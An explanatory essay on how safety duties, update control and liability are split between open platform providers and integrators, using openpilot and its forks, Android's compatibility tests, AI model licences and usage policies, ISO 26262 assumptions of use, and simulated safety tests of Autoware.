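# Dividing safety responsibility between open platform providers and the firms that build on them

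## Platform providers, integrators and the duties they divide

Many products that can injure people run on software that their makers did not write. A platform provider, or upstream party, develops and maintains a common base, such as a phone operating system, a driving program or an AI model. An integrator, or downstream party, adapts that base and sells a product or service built on it. Dividing safety responsibility between them means deciding who tests and warns before a product goes on sale, who repairs it afterwards, and who compensates anyone it injures. Licences, contracts, technical design and law all affect the answer, and they sometimes point to different parties.

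A crash in Louisiana in February 2026 involved most of the possible parties in such a chain. A Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car that was stopped in the left lane with its warning lights on, and two passengers in the back of the Toyota died, according to a state police account that seems to match the federal record. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, identifies the driving software in the Toyota as FrogPilot. FrogPilot is a fork of openpilot, which means that its developers modified a copy of openpilot's open code and maintain it separately. openpilot comes from comma.ai, an American company that sells a windscreen-mounted device to run it. The device steers, accelerates and brakes through the car's own controls.

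In September 2026 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and about 30,000 comma.ai devices. *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026) reported that the agency listed five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles, which killed three people and injured eleven. NHTSA suspects that openpilot did not adequately detect or respond to the vehicles ahead.

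That is a suspicion about shared code, and a preliminary evaluation does not settle it. FrogPilot's maintainers may or may not have changed the relevant part. It is also uncertain whether openpilot controlled the brakes. On some car models it only steers, while the factory cruise control keeps the distance and brakes, according to the Chinese trade article *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (汽车商业评论, 2026). comma.ai also deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake, according to IT之家, and warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can affect its performance. If a victim's family alleged a fault, comma.ai might therefore respond that the system was operating within its published limits, which leave emergency braking to the driver.

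### Prevention, repair and payment

People often use the word "responsibility" without distinguishing between safety obligations (who should have prevented a crash like this), update control (who can fix the software in cars already on the road) and liability (who pays). These can fall to different parties.

Safety obligations are duties to design carefully, test, warn and monitor for problems. In the Louisiana chain, they could fall on comma.ai, which wrote the original code and knew that stationary vehicles were a weak point, or on FrogPilot's maintainers, who decided what to change and release. The driver chose to install the software and had to watch the road. Toyota made the brakes and steering but had no part in the driver's choice.

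Update control is the practical ability to change the software or model running in products already in use. comma.ai can correct openpilot and publish a new release, but a car running FrogPilot gets the correction only after FrogPilot's maintainers have copied it into their own version. comma.ai has some leverage over forks. In its documentation page *Safety*, it threatens to ban forks that weaken its safety checks, and their users, from its servers. However, a ban would not correct the software already running in a car.

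Liability is the legal duty to compensate. comma.ai offers openpilot with no warranty of fitness for any purpose, and the maintainers of Apilot, a fork that comma.ai has listed as unsafe, tell users that accidents are the users' own responsibility. A court may still find either party liable despite its notice. A firm that pays a victim may have recourse, the right to recover money from another liable firm.

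Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, writes that the company that puts an AI product on the market will generally bear the legal liability, and only afterwards seek a share of the cost from its suppliers. If that company rents its model from a provider, it may owe compensation for a fault that only the provider can remove.

### Phones, cars and AI models

*Open-Source Autonomous Driving Software Platforms* (Jung, Paek and Kong, 2025) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a software platform is a foundation on which outsiders can build their own products or services. Phones are the longest-running example. Google maintains Android and publishes its core source code, and phone makers such as Samsung and Xiaomi adapt it to their hardware. A maker that wants Google's apps on its phones must first show that its modified version passes a set of compatibility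 checks. Google's security fixes also go through the maker before they reach the phone's owner, which often delays them.

The three well-known open platforms for driving software, Autoware, Apollo and openpilot, require different things of their users. Jung and colleagues put Autoware and Apollo, which belongs to the Chinese company Baidu, at automation level 4 or above, where the car can drive itself under set conditions without a driver ready to step in. openpilot only assists a driver. Autoware's licence lets anyone modify the code and sell the result. According to the Autoware Foundation's *Open source philosophy*, Autoware's code is split into Core, which the foundation maintains and strictly controls, and Universe, a collection of packages that companies, individuals and research groups contribute and maintain themselves. An integrator that takes code from both therefore depends on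 several maintainers with different standards.

With openpilot, the integrator may be a private motorist rather than a firm. comma.ai advertises a 15-minute installation that buyers do themselves, and the set-up screen lets them install other software, including a fork, by entering its web address. A motorist who assembles the final driving system this way has no test track, no safety engineers and probably no product liability insurance. Most schemes for dividing responsibility are designed for integrators that are companies.

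The AI platforms rest on foundation models, which are large models that developers train for many uses and others adapt. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps a hosted model on its own servers or a partner's, and integrators send it requests through an API (a programming interface). Cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google offer models from several developers under one account. Hugging Face hosts models that other organisations upload, many of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters. The company that distributes a model through a cloud marketplace or Hugging Face often did not train it, so the upstream side often contains at least two parties.

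These chains are long, and outsiders know little about them. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, collected over 13,000 public documents and found links among about 9,700 organisations. Their map leaves out private deals. They treat "upstream" and "downstream" as relative terms, because one organisation can buy from a second and supply a third. In driving, for example, Autoware is a platform to the firms that use it, and it runs on ROS 2, a robotics platform with its own maintainers.

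### What "open" means

The word "open" covers at least four arrangements on these platforms. A provider may let outsiders read its source code but not change it. It may let them modify and redistribute the code. It may publish a model's weights but not its training data. Or it may offer an API that any customer can sign up for, without giving access to the model itself. Brown compares several supply arrangements and finds that the developer has the most control over use when customers can only send queries, and less knowledge and control when it hands over the model or the code. The table applies that comparison to the four forms of openness.

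| Form of openness | Who can inspect | Who can alter | Who can monitor use | Who can update products in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable source only | Anyone can read the code | The provider | Whoever operates the product | The provider writes the fix; whoever controls the device installs it |
| Source that anyone may modify | Anyone can read the code | Anyone | The integrator; the provider only if products send data back | The provider for its own releases; a fork's maintainers for theirs |
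| Downloadable weights | Anyone can test the model, but training data may stay secret | Anyone with the skill and hardware | The integrator | The integrator, by replacing its own copy |
| Open API | The provider; the integrator sees only inputs and outputs | The provider; the integrator within limits that the provider sets | The provider sees requests; the integrator sees results in its product | The provider, for all its customers |

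Integrators have to inspect and alter open model weights differently from open source code. An engineer can read a braking routine and find the line that caps deceleration, but a file of weights contains no such line, so inspecting a model mostly means running it on many inputs and studying the outputs. Altering a model usually means fine-tuning it, which is further training on new data, and the integrator then has to test it again.

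A provider that offers a model through an API can watch for misuse, block a customer and correct the model centrally. Once it publishes the weights for download, it can do none of this for the copies that others hold, though it can release a better version and hope that integrators adopt it.

### What neither side can see

Responsibility is hard to divide because the provider knows the component and the integrator knows how it will be used, but neither knows both. Brown gives the example of a tool that looks for cancer in lung X-rays and uses a speech model bought from another company to transcribe doctors' comments. The speech company knows what recordings it trained the model on, but the toolmaker and the hospital know how one misheard word could affect a patient's report.

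Even with physical parts, firms can be slow to combine such knowledge. In February 2025 Volvo Trucks recalled 13 trucks because of loose hardware inside battery packs from BorgWarner and Akasol, a company BorgWarner had acquired. Volvo widened the recall three times, to 174 trucks. Cummins, Nova Bus, Mack and Gillig also filed recalls over the supplier's packs and later widened them. BorgWarner, which supplied all five companies, filed last, based on its customers' filings, and its recall grew to 543 packs. Failures had often occurred outside the recalled populations, and in October 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into how the companies had decided what to recall. Tracing the defect involved a countable set of packs sold to a few known customers, whereas the publisher of a freely downloadable model may not know who its customers are.

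*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of the problem to commercial confidentiality, which keeps knowledge of risks inside each firm, and part to firms not realising they have created a risk. Brown also cites interviews by the researchers David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus with 27 AI practitioners, who readily acknowledged harms but nearly always regarded dealing with them as somebody else's job.

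A provider can narrow the gap by stating an assumption of use, a condition about the finished product that must be true for the component's safety claims to hold. openpilot's main assumption is that the driver is alert, and comma.ai adds in *Safety* that alertness is necessary but not sufficient. Such a statement helps only if the integrator keeps the condition true. Integrators also have to give providers information. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, asks developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on changes and actual effects. This request is sensible, but it is hardest to meet where anyone can copy the model freely. As Brown notes, a developer that wants to warn every user about a faulty model needs a record of who they are, and downloads may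 not leave one.

### Two simple answers

One option is to hold the provider responsible. The best reason to do so is that the provider can fix a fault once for everyone who builds on its system. European civil society groups cited by Brown observed that several hundred applications may be built on a single general-purpose model and inherit any failure in it. The same groups argued in 2022 that moving all the legal obligations to integrators would make systems less safe, because integrators often lack the skills and access to change anything. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) similarly argues that owning a deployed system does not by itself make a firm responsible for layers it cannot control.

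The best reason to hold the integrator responsible instead is that harm depends on use, which the integrator chooses. The NTIA accepts that nobody can identify every risk before deployment, and an integrator's fine-tuning may reduce a danger or add to it. An old precedent for this position is MacPherson v. Buick (1916), in which New York's highest court held that Buick could not sell a car without putting its component parts through "ordinary and simple tests". Like an integrator today, Buick assembled parts into a product and sold the whole.

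The precedent applies only in part. It is fair to expect an integrator to test a foundation model on its own tasks, restrict what the model may do, or decide against using it. But no ordinary and simple test covers everything the model might do, and an integrator cannot repair a fault it finds in a hosted model. The case for holding the provider responsible also weakens once others can alter the platform. comma.ai cannot reasonably answer for every change in every fork, especially one that removes its safeguards. Even the civil society groups wanted deployers to handle human oversight, logging and testing for the particular use.

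Both answers depend on who has knowledge and control, which varies with the form of openness, as the table shows. A single rule for "the provider" or "the integrator" will therefore be wrong for some platforms. EU law makes one adjustment for this by treating a firm that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system as its provider, which makes the firm responsible for the result. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* goes further and would divide responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. Those criteria are reasonable but can conflict. If the weakness in the Louisiana crash came from the original openpilot code, comma.ai contributed it and knew of it, FrogPilot's maintainers controlled the version in the car, and the driver had the last chance to brake. A regulator would have to decide which of those facts matters most.

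## Licences, compatibility tests and access conditions

An open platform provider's licence usually disclaims responsibility for whatever others build with its code. Some providers still exert control over those products because they control something else that integrators need, such as an app store, a brand name or a server. For example, a phone maker can modify Android freely, but it will struggle to sell phones in most countries without the Play Store, and Google decides which phones may include it.

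### What "as is" means

The MIT licence, which comma.ai uses for openpilot, lets anyone use, change and sell the code, provided that copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The software comes "as is", with no warranty of its quality or fitness for any purpose, and the licence disclaims liability for any damage that follows from its use. A firm that builds a car around MIT-licensed code therefore has no warranty under the licence to sue on if the code makes the car brake late.

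Apache 2.0, the licence of Autoware, Apollo and most of Android's published code, contains the same two disclaimers at greater length. It also makes the recipient alone responsible for deciding whether the software suits its purpose. A firm may sell its customers a warranty on Apache-licensed code, but only in its own name, and it must indemnify the code's contributors against any claims that result from the warranty. The licence does not grant permission to use the licensor's trademarks, so a provider can publish all its code and still control the use of its name.

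comma.ai adds an indemnity clause. The openpilot notice, which Apilot reproduces, obliges any user to compensate comma.ai, its staff and even its customers for claims, damages and lawyers' fees that result from that user's use of the software. A disclaimer only defeats the user's own claim, whereas an indemnity covers claims by other people. If an injured pedestrian sued comma.ai, the company could ask the driver to reimburse it. The same notice declares in capitals that openpilot is alpha-quality research software and "not a product".

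These clauses may not protect comma.ai much. Under the indemnity, it can recover only what the driver is able to pay, and few private motorists could cover a claim for several deaths. An injured pedestrian would not have agreed to either clause, and the law often stops firms from excluding liability for injury by contract.

### How openpilot became open source

comma.ai originally meant to sell a finished product. In September 2016 its founder, George Hotz, presented the comma one, a $999 kit with a $24 monthly subscription. According to Tobe (2016), in *The delicate balance between brilliance, safety and arrogance*, it replaced the rear-view mirror in certain Hondas and Acuras and connected to the car's steering, brakes, accelerator and radar.

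NHTSA wrote to Hotz on 27 October, classing the kit as replacement motor vehicle equipment and comma.ai as a manufacturer of such equipment, with the legal duties that follow. An accompanying special order contained 15 requests for information, which comma.ai had to answer under oath or risk a fine of up to $21,000 a day. NHTSA asked how owners would install the device, on which roads and in what weather it was safe, and what testing supported those answers. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* gives the deadline as 10 November and calls most of the questions "fairly pedestrian".

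NHTSA did not ban the kit. *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (The Truth About Cars, 2016) quotes the agency as encouraging comma.ai to delay "unless and until you can ensure it is safe". The agency also warned that it could prohibit sales of a defective device, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016). Hotz cancelled the product the day after the letter was dated. He complained on Twitter that NHTSA had opened with threats and that dealing with regulators and lawyers "isn't worth it". This was a strange reason to stop, since a company about to sell equipment that controls a car's brakes should already have known on which roads and in what weather it was safe.

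On 30 November comma.ai put the openpilot code on GitHub, along with plans for a device called the Neo that people could build themselves. Fortune (2016) reported that the company had redesigned parts of the Neo to make this easier. Explaining his motive, Hotz said that "NHTSA only regulates physical products that are sold" and compared open-source software to speech, according to Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016). He told VentureBeat that nothing in the announcement was for sale and promised to warn NHTSA before that changed. comma.ai did not release the driving data behind the software. Asked how he would make money, Hotz said he wanted to "own the network" of self-driving cars.

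Lawyers disagreed about whether releasing the code would protect George Hotz. Most of those interviewed for IEEE Spectrum's *Who's Liable for George Hotz's Self-Driving Software?* thought that anyone who used the code did so at their own risk. Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that code is like instructions, and that the US Constitution generally protects people who publish instructions, even dangerous ones. She thought the argument was stronger here because users had to combine the software with hardware themselves. Lawrence Rosen, who specialises in open-source licences, agreed that the code was not a product, but thought comma.ai might be at risk if it failed to warn people properly.

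The software lawyers Heather Meeker and Michael Overly were less sure. Meeker accepted that open source is a "buyer beware" model but pointed out that a court might decide the code was a product, and that giving it away would not necessarily protect the developer. Someone who hands out free light bulbs that explode can still be liable. Overly noted that the licence binds only people who download the code. An injured third party could sue for negligence, so he recommended an extra contract in which users promise to cover the developer's losses. openpilot now has an indemnity clause that does roughly the same thing.

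The argument from speech is weaker today than it was in 2016. Because comma.ai now sells a ready-made device, buyers no longer take most of the extra steps that Walsh relied on. NHTSA is evaluating both the device and the code.

### Android's route from free code to Google's apps

Google also gives code away, but a phone maker that wants to sell a mainstream phone has three more steps to complete.

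A device maker starts by copying a version of Android from the Android Open Source Project, which Google leads. A single version comes in many variants. *Trust, But Verify*, by Possemato, Aonzo and colleagues, reports that Google published 47 base images for Android 9. The maker adds drivers for its hardware and its own apps, and often changes core services or security settings. It can sell the result as a generic device without asking Google for anything. Amazon's Fire tablets run on a modified version of this kind, known as a fork.

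To call the device Android-compatible, the maker must also follow the Compatibility Definition Document, which lists requirements in ordinary language. The Android 17 edition (Android Open Source Project, *1. Introduction*) separates requirements from recommendations. For example, a handheld device must reserve at least 4 GB of storage for apps' private data, and every device must offer a factory reset that deletes the user's data. If the document or its tests do not cover an issue, or are ambiguous or incomplete, the device maker is responsible for ensuring compatibility.

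The maker next runs the Compatibility Test Suite, a set of automated checks, on a real device with the final software it intends to ship. A person then runs a second set of tests for things a program cannot judge alone, such as whether the camera works correctly. Phones on Android 8 or later also go through the Vendor Test Suite, which checks the layer that connects Android to the maker's hardware.

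The last step is the licence for Google's apps. The maker signs a Mobile Application Distribution Agreement with Google and runs another test suite specific to those apps, according to Esper, a company that helps businesses manage Android devices. The maker then gets the Play Store, Gmail, Maps and the underlying services that many other developers' apps need to work properly. Refusal is therefore a serious threat even to a company that already has all of Android's core code for free.

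### What the tests check and what they miss

The tests are much better at checking whether apps will run than whether a phone is secure. Possemato and colleagues collected 2,907 versions of phone software from 42 makers, released between 2010 and 2020. All carried the Android brand and Google's apps, so their makers should have completed every step. Yet 579 versions, about 20%, broke at least one mandatory rule, including 11 of Google's own.

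Some makers seem to have disabled safeguards deliberately. Android includes "neverallow" rules, which stop a maker from compiling software that would give a program dangerous permissions. A maker whose changes conflict with a rule is supposed to redesign the changes, but it can also delete the rule and compile again. Of the 1,533 versions that Possemato and colleagues could check, 443 contained permissions that the original rules forbid, including 121 of the 141 versions of Android 8.0. The researchers also found faults that should have been easy to catch, as 162 phone kernels, the innermost part of the operating system, lacked settings that the Vendor Test Suite requires.

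In *Beneath the Surface*, Bandara, Pletinckx and colleagues found similar gaps in a larger, more recent collection covering 16,789 phone models running Android 9 to 15. They looked at the code that encrypts a phone's internet connections. Among models that Google had certified, 36% did not carry the required list of root certificates, which determines which organisations a phone trusts to confirm that a website is genuine. On phones with Xiaomi's MIUI software, one function always reports that unencrypted traffic is allowed, even when the app's developer has forbidden it. The function keeps its usual name, so apps that call it run normally. Bandara and colleagues credit the compatibility tests with keeping most such names intact, and they cite Google's own research as evidence that a phone can pass the tests and still break the rules.

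Certified phones with plain violations reached customers partly because the automated tests cover only some of the written requirements. Makers also run the tests themselves, so Google largely has to trust the results. The project acknowledges in its own document that "no software test package is fully comprehensive" and advises makers to change as little as possible. Google could check more than it does. Possemato and colleagues' system needed about 20 minutes to analyse each version, so the time required hardly explains why these phones reached customers. Bandara and colleagues did find fewer harmful changes from Android 12 onwards, which they tentatively attribute to Google's redesign of the system and the accompanying tests.

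### openpilot's rules for forks

comma.ai has no app store to withhold, and its rules for forks are much shorter. A fork must not disable or weaken driver monitoring, the camera system that warns a distracted driver. It must also keep the checks on excessive actuation, which stop the software from steering, braking or accelerating too hard. If its maintainers change any of the dedicated safety code, they must keep comma.ai's full safety test suite, add tests for whatever they changed and pass all of them. They also lose the right to use the openpilot trademark. These rules stand in *Safety*, and the penalty for breaking them is the server ban.

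An earlier post on comma.ai's blog, *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, explains the thinking. Most of openpilot runs on the windscreen device, but its commands reach the car through a separate interface called the panda. The panda's code blocks commands that are too abrupt and cuts openpilot off when the driver brakes. comma.ai therefore told developers to "feel free to mess with" the driving models, the controls and even the sensors, as long as they left the panda code and driver monitoring alone. This division is sensible because a small, stable piece of code limits what the rest can do, and the provider only has to police that piece.

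But the safety code guards only against sudden or unwanted movements, because the blog post argues that "doing nothing is always a safe option" in a system with an attentive driver. NHTSA is now investigating crashes in which cars ran into stopped or slow vehicles, where the suspected fault is a failure to react. A fork could change the driving model so that it detects stationary cars less reliably, yet still pass every test in the suite and keep the trademark. To guard against that danger, comma.ai relies on driver monitoring and the driver.

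Two forks have responded to the rules in opposite ways. sunnypilot adopted them. In *Prohibited Safety Modifications*, its maintainers promise that all official versions follow comma.ai's policy, and they list changes they will not accept, including any feature that automatically resumes speed control when the driver releases the brake. Anyone who adds a forbidden change risks a ban from both sunnypilot's and comma.ai's channels, so the integrator helps enforce the provider's rules on people further downstream.

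Apilot, the fork on comma.ai's unsafe list, has an option that turns cruise control on when the driver releases the brake, which is almost exactly the feature that sunnypilot forbids. Its maintainers write in Korean that they have modified the panda code, and they warn users that comma.ai will ban devices that upload data. A banned user can still drive with Apilot but loses online services such as access to recorded drives, and comma.ai loses the data that might have shown how the fork behaves on the road.

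The trademark gives comma.ai a second means of control. In *Sent C&D on MIT Licensed Code*, an apparently unconfirmed forum post, a user describes a letter from comma.ai's lawyers alleging trademark infringement. As quoted in the post, the lawyers object that the user had modified openpilot to manipulate the steering by reporting a false vehicle speed, and had discussed this with other people. If the account is accurate, comma.ai used trademark law to address a safety problem because the MIT licence gave it no right to forbid the change.

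### Conditions on AI models

Providers of hosted models are in a stronger position than Google or comma.ai, because an integrator's product stops working without the hosted model. Their usage policies also restrict more of what integrators do. OpenAI's October 2025 policies forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including the safety components of products, without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy requires a qualified professional to review the model's output in certain consumer-facing uses, such as medical or legal advice, before it reaches the person concerned.

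A provider can enforce some of these terms much better than others. Customers' requests may reveal weapons development or fraud, but not whether a doctor read the output before a patient did. The provider must either demand an audit or trust the customer on this, as Google trusts phone makers to run their own tests. Terminating a firm's account is also a poor remedy for carelessness, because it takes the product away from people who rely on it and use it carefully.

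Open-weight licences range from almost no conditions to long lists of forbidden uses. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its R1 model under the MIT licence in January 2025, and OpenAI used Apache 2.0 for its gpt-oss models that August. Neither licence forbids any particular use. Meta's July 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 incorporates a policy that forbids many uses, including those that risk death or injury in the operation of transport technology or heavy machinery. The licence also disclaims warranties, requires users to indemnify Meta against third-party claims, and lets Meta terminate the licence of anyone who breaks the terms. The user must then delete the model.

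A court could order an identifiable company to comply, and a large carmaker would probably not risk the lawsuit. The clause achieves very little against an anonymous user, or a firm in a country where Meta has little prospect of suing. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta said this broke its policy, but the company had no way to switch the model off.

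In the 2022 licence for the image generator Stable Diffusion, the developers reserve the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise" and ask users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. But the developers had no technical means of restricting a copy on somebody else's computer.

| Condition | Hosted model | Downloaded weights, licence with use restrictions | Downloaded weights, MIT or Apache 2.0 |
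|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous uses | The provider can screen requests and block them | The provider can sue a user it can identify | The licence contains no such condition |
| Human review of outputs | The provider must trust the customer or audit it | The provider must trust the user or audit it | The licence contains no such condition |
| Loss of access after a breach | The provider can close the account at once | The provider can demand deletion, but the copy still runs | The provider can act only on breaches of the few formal terms, and the copy still runs |
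| No misuse of the provider's name | The provider can use trademark law | The provider can use trademark law | The provider can use trademark law |

Android's example suggests that open-weight developers lack continuing leverage over the firms that use their models. Android's code is as free to copy as a model's weights, but a phone maker needs the Play Store for every new phone it sells, whereas an integrator needs nothing more from the developer once it has downloaded the weights. Open-weight developers could offer something that integrators keep needing, such as certified versions, security monitoring or early access to the next model, and make it conditional on safety tests. This would influence reputable firms, but someone who wanted the model for a forbidden purpose would do without these benefits.

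### The competition objection

A provider that can refuse something essential can also use that power to protect its own business. The European Commission accused Google of doing this with Android. Google let phone makers install the Play Store and Google Search only if they signed an anti-fragmentation agreement, a promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved, such as Amazon's fork. Google also required makers who wanted the Play Store to pre-install its search app and, later, its Chrome browser (PPC Land, 2026). In 2018 the Commission fined Google €4.34 billion for these and other restrictions.

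Google argued that the agreements protected against fragmentation, because apps would fail on some phones and the whole platform would suffer if incompatible versions spread. The Commission replied that Google could have required phones with its own apps to meet its technical requirements without preventing their makers from also selling phones that ran forks. It also found no credible evidence that forks would break down or fail to run apps.

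The courts rejected Google's defence as well. In 2022, the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision on revenue-sharing deals and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Google Android* (2026) that the agreements were liable to limit the market for incompatible versions of Android and so strengthen Google's dominant position, and that the lower court was entitled to reject Google's justifications.

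The Commission's first reply is the more convincing one. Selling a fork without Google's apps does not make the same company's certified phones less safe, and certified phones had many security problems of their own. The decision also let Google keep its compatibility tests. In October 2018 Google changed its European terms so that makers could sell both certified phones and forks, but it still requires certified phones to pass the tests.

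The ruling concerns dominant companies, which comma.ai is not, but large AI providers may one day face the same objection. Many of them forbid customers to use their models to build competing models. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its Claude models for breaking its terms, Wired reported, but Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. A dominant provider could probably defend requiring a medical product to pass safety tests before using its model. It would have more trouble defending a rule that bars the product's maker from also selling a product built on a rival's model.

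## What platform providers tell integrators about safety

Besides knowing what a platform's licence allows, an integrator has to know what the platform can do safely. Carmakers have long had this problem with the parts they buy. A supplier may design a chip or a program years before anyone knows which cars will use it, but the supplier still has to give each carmaker usable evidence of safety. The car industry has a strict method for providing this evidence. Comparing that method with the documents that come with open driving software and AI models shows what those documents leave out.

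### Certifying a part before the product exists

ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, covers dangers caused by malfunctioning electronics and software. The standard's term for a part developed without knowledge of the final vehicle is a "safety element out of context". *Best Practice Guideline Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), published by the German electrical industry association ZVEI, explains how the supplier and the integrator share the work.

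The supplier begins by assuming a use. For example, a firm that writes software to process wheel-speed signals might assume that a carmaker will use it to control a steering lock, which must never engage while the car is moving. From this the firm derives an assumed safety requirement that the software must never report a speed of zero for a moving car. It gives the requirement an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D (the strictest), which determines how rigorously it must develop and test the software.

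The supplier cannot control some conditions, such as whether another program can overwrite the software's memory. It lists these as assumptions of use in a safety manual, along with the assumed requirements and integration instructions. It also writes a safety case, the argument and evidence that the component meets its requirements. The safety case holds only if the integrator satisfies all the assumptions that apply.

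The integrator first works out what could go wrong in its own vehicle, derives its own safety requirements and compares them with the ones the supplier assumed. It then checks each assumption of use. If one is false, the integrator must add a safety measure or choose another component. It must also provide any safety function that the component lacks, and make sure that functions it does not need cannot run by accident. ZVEI warns that integrators can easily overlook this work. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions*, part of the safety manual for some of the company's chips, requires the system integrator to verify and fulfil every assumption.

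Most contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance with ISO 26262, according to ZVEI, though the standard is not a law or a condition of vehicle type approval. Open-source projects usually have no such contract, but they could still use the method. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) considers Jailhouse, an open-source program that partitions a computer so that critical software can run safely beside other software. The paper suggests that Jailhouse could qualify as a safety element out of context, even though it was not written for cars. Certification would probably take much more work, according to the paper, and someone would have to pay for it.

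An obvious weakness of the method is that neither firm can check an assumption that nobody wrote down. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends that firms argue explicitly why their list of assumptions is complete. An auditor can then ask whether the manufacturer has considered everything relevant about where the product will operate, and the supplier everything relevant about how its component will fit into the product.

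### A faster vehicle with the same sensor

Suppose that a supplier sells a perception component, the software that finds objects in camera or laser data. The supplier has shown that it reliably detects a stationary car 60 metres ahead, in vehicles travelling at up to 60 km/h. The safety manual assumes that the vehicle begins braking one second after the object comes within range, and then slows by 5 metres per second every second (5 m/s²). The stopping distance is:

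*d = vt + v² / 2a*

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* is the delay before braking and *a* is the deceleration. An integrator now puts the component into a vehicle that travels at 100 km/h. The table compares this vehicle with the one the supplier assumed, and with a vehicle that keeps to 60 km/h but brakes more gently.

| Vehicle | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Stopping distance | Compared with the 60 m range |
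|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h, braking at 5 m/s² | 16.7 m | 27.8 m | 44.4 m | 15.6 m to spare |
| 100 km/h, braking at 5 m/s² | 27.8 m | 77.2 m | 104.9 m | 44.9 m too long |
| 60 km/h, braking at 3 m/s² | 16.7 m | 46.3 m | 63.0 m | 3.0 m too long |

The faster vehicle exceeds the assumed speed limit. It would still be travelling at about 76 km/h when it hit the stationary car. Harder braking could not prevent the collision, because the vehicle would need to slow at about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can manage even on a dry road. The integrator could limit the vehicle to 72 km/h, but the stopping distance at that speed is exactly 60 metres, which would leave no margin. Otherwise, the integrator needs a component with a much longer range.

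The gently braking vehicle obeys the speed limit and still hits the car, which an integrator would miss if it read only the headline figures of 60 km/h and 60 metres. Such gentle braking is realistic. In one simulated test in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), Autoware had to brake at more than 4.3 m/s² to avoid a vehicle cutting in. It started braking within a second, but its deceleration peaked at only 3 m/s².

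In all three vehicles the perception component works exactly as its supplier promised. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it is the wrong standard for this danger. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10*, the guide that explains safety elements out of context, expressly excludes "nominal performance", or how well a system performs when nothing is broken. ISO 21448, a companion standard from 2022, covers hazards from performance limits. It has its own version of the out-of-context method, which *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies to a program that plans a car's path. The supplier again documents its assumptions, and the carmaker tests whether they hold for the whole vehicle.

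### The evidence on Autoware

Open driving platforms give integrators much less than this. An article on Autoware's website describes the software as widely used for prototypes and for tests in constrained conditions, but notes that it "does not have pre-certification for functional safety" for mass production. According to the article, firms that want to sell a product should follow a more rigorous process, with tests and documentation at every level of the design.

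The article also promotes eMCOS, an operating system that its maker, eSOL, was seeking to have certified as a safety element out of context. eSOL argues that eMCOS can guarantee how quickly a task will finish, which ordinary Linux cannot. This would help with timing, but certifying the operating system does not show that the driving software running on it will detect a pedestrian.

Outside researchers have supplied some of the missing evidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware's Universe packages in a simulation of the University of Michigan's test track. They chose 14 driving skills, such as turning right or responding to a pedestrian, and ran 33 to 99 cases for most of them. They repeated each case three times, and Autoware failed a skill if it collided even once.

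Autoware passed six of the 14. It avoided pedestrians at a crosswalk but hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 79% of tests. It collided with oncoming vehicles that strayed into its lane in 71%. Even where it passed, it was often overcautious, and it overreacted 81% of the time when a vehicle cut in.

Liu and colleagues also let Autoware drive freely in simulated traffic. Serious situations are rare on real roads, so they made other vehicles behave dangerously more often and corrected for this statistically. The estimated crash rate was about one per 330 miles, or 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. Official crash data leave out many minor bumps, so the true ratio may be lower, but these omissions could hardly explain a factor of 1,000. The simulation was set in daylight with no rain and a speed limit of 30 mph, so the conditions were not especially hard.

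Tran, Tomita and Aoki (2025), in *Autoware Safety Analysis in cutin, cutout, and deceleration scenarios*, used a benchmark from Japan's carmakers, which asks whether an automated car does at least as well as a model of a competent and careful human driver. They simulated three manoeuvres away from junctions, and in each one Autoware had some collisions that the careful driver would have avoided:

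- **Cut-in:** Autoware was travelling at 30 km/h when a vehicle doing 10 km/h moved into its lane 11 metres ahead. Autoware hit it, both with laser sensing alone and with laser and camera combined.
- **Cut-out:** Autoware was following a vehicle at 50 km/h when that vehicle swerved to avoid a stopped one, about 46 metres ahead of Autoware. Autoware hit the stopped vehicle with both sensor set-ups.
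- **Braking:** The vehicle ahead stopped very hard from 20 km/h. The researchers report a collision for the combined laser and camera set-up.

The formula for stopping distance suggests that the cut-out crash was avoidable, because a car that began braking one second after the manoeuvre started would have needed to decelerate at only slightly more than 3 m/s². The braking test shows that a firm cannot assume an extra sensor will make its vehicle safer, reasonable as that expectation is, without testing that exact configuration.

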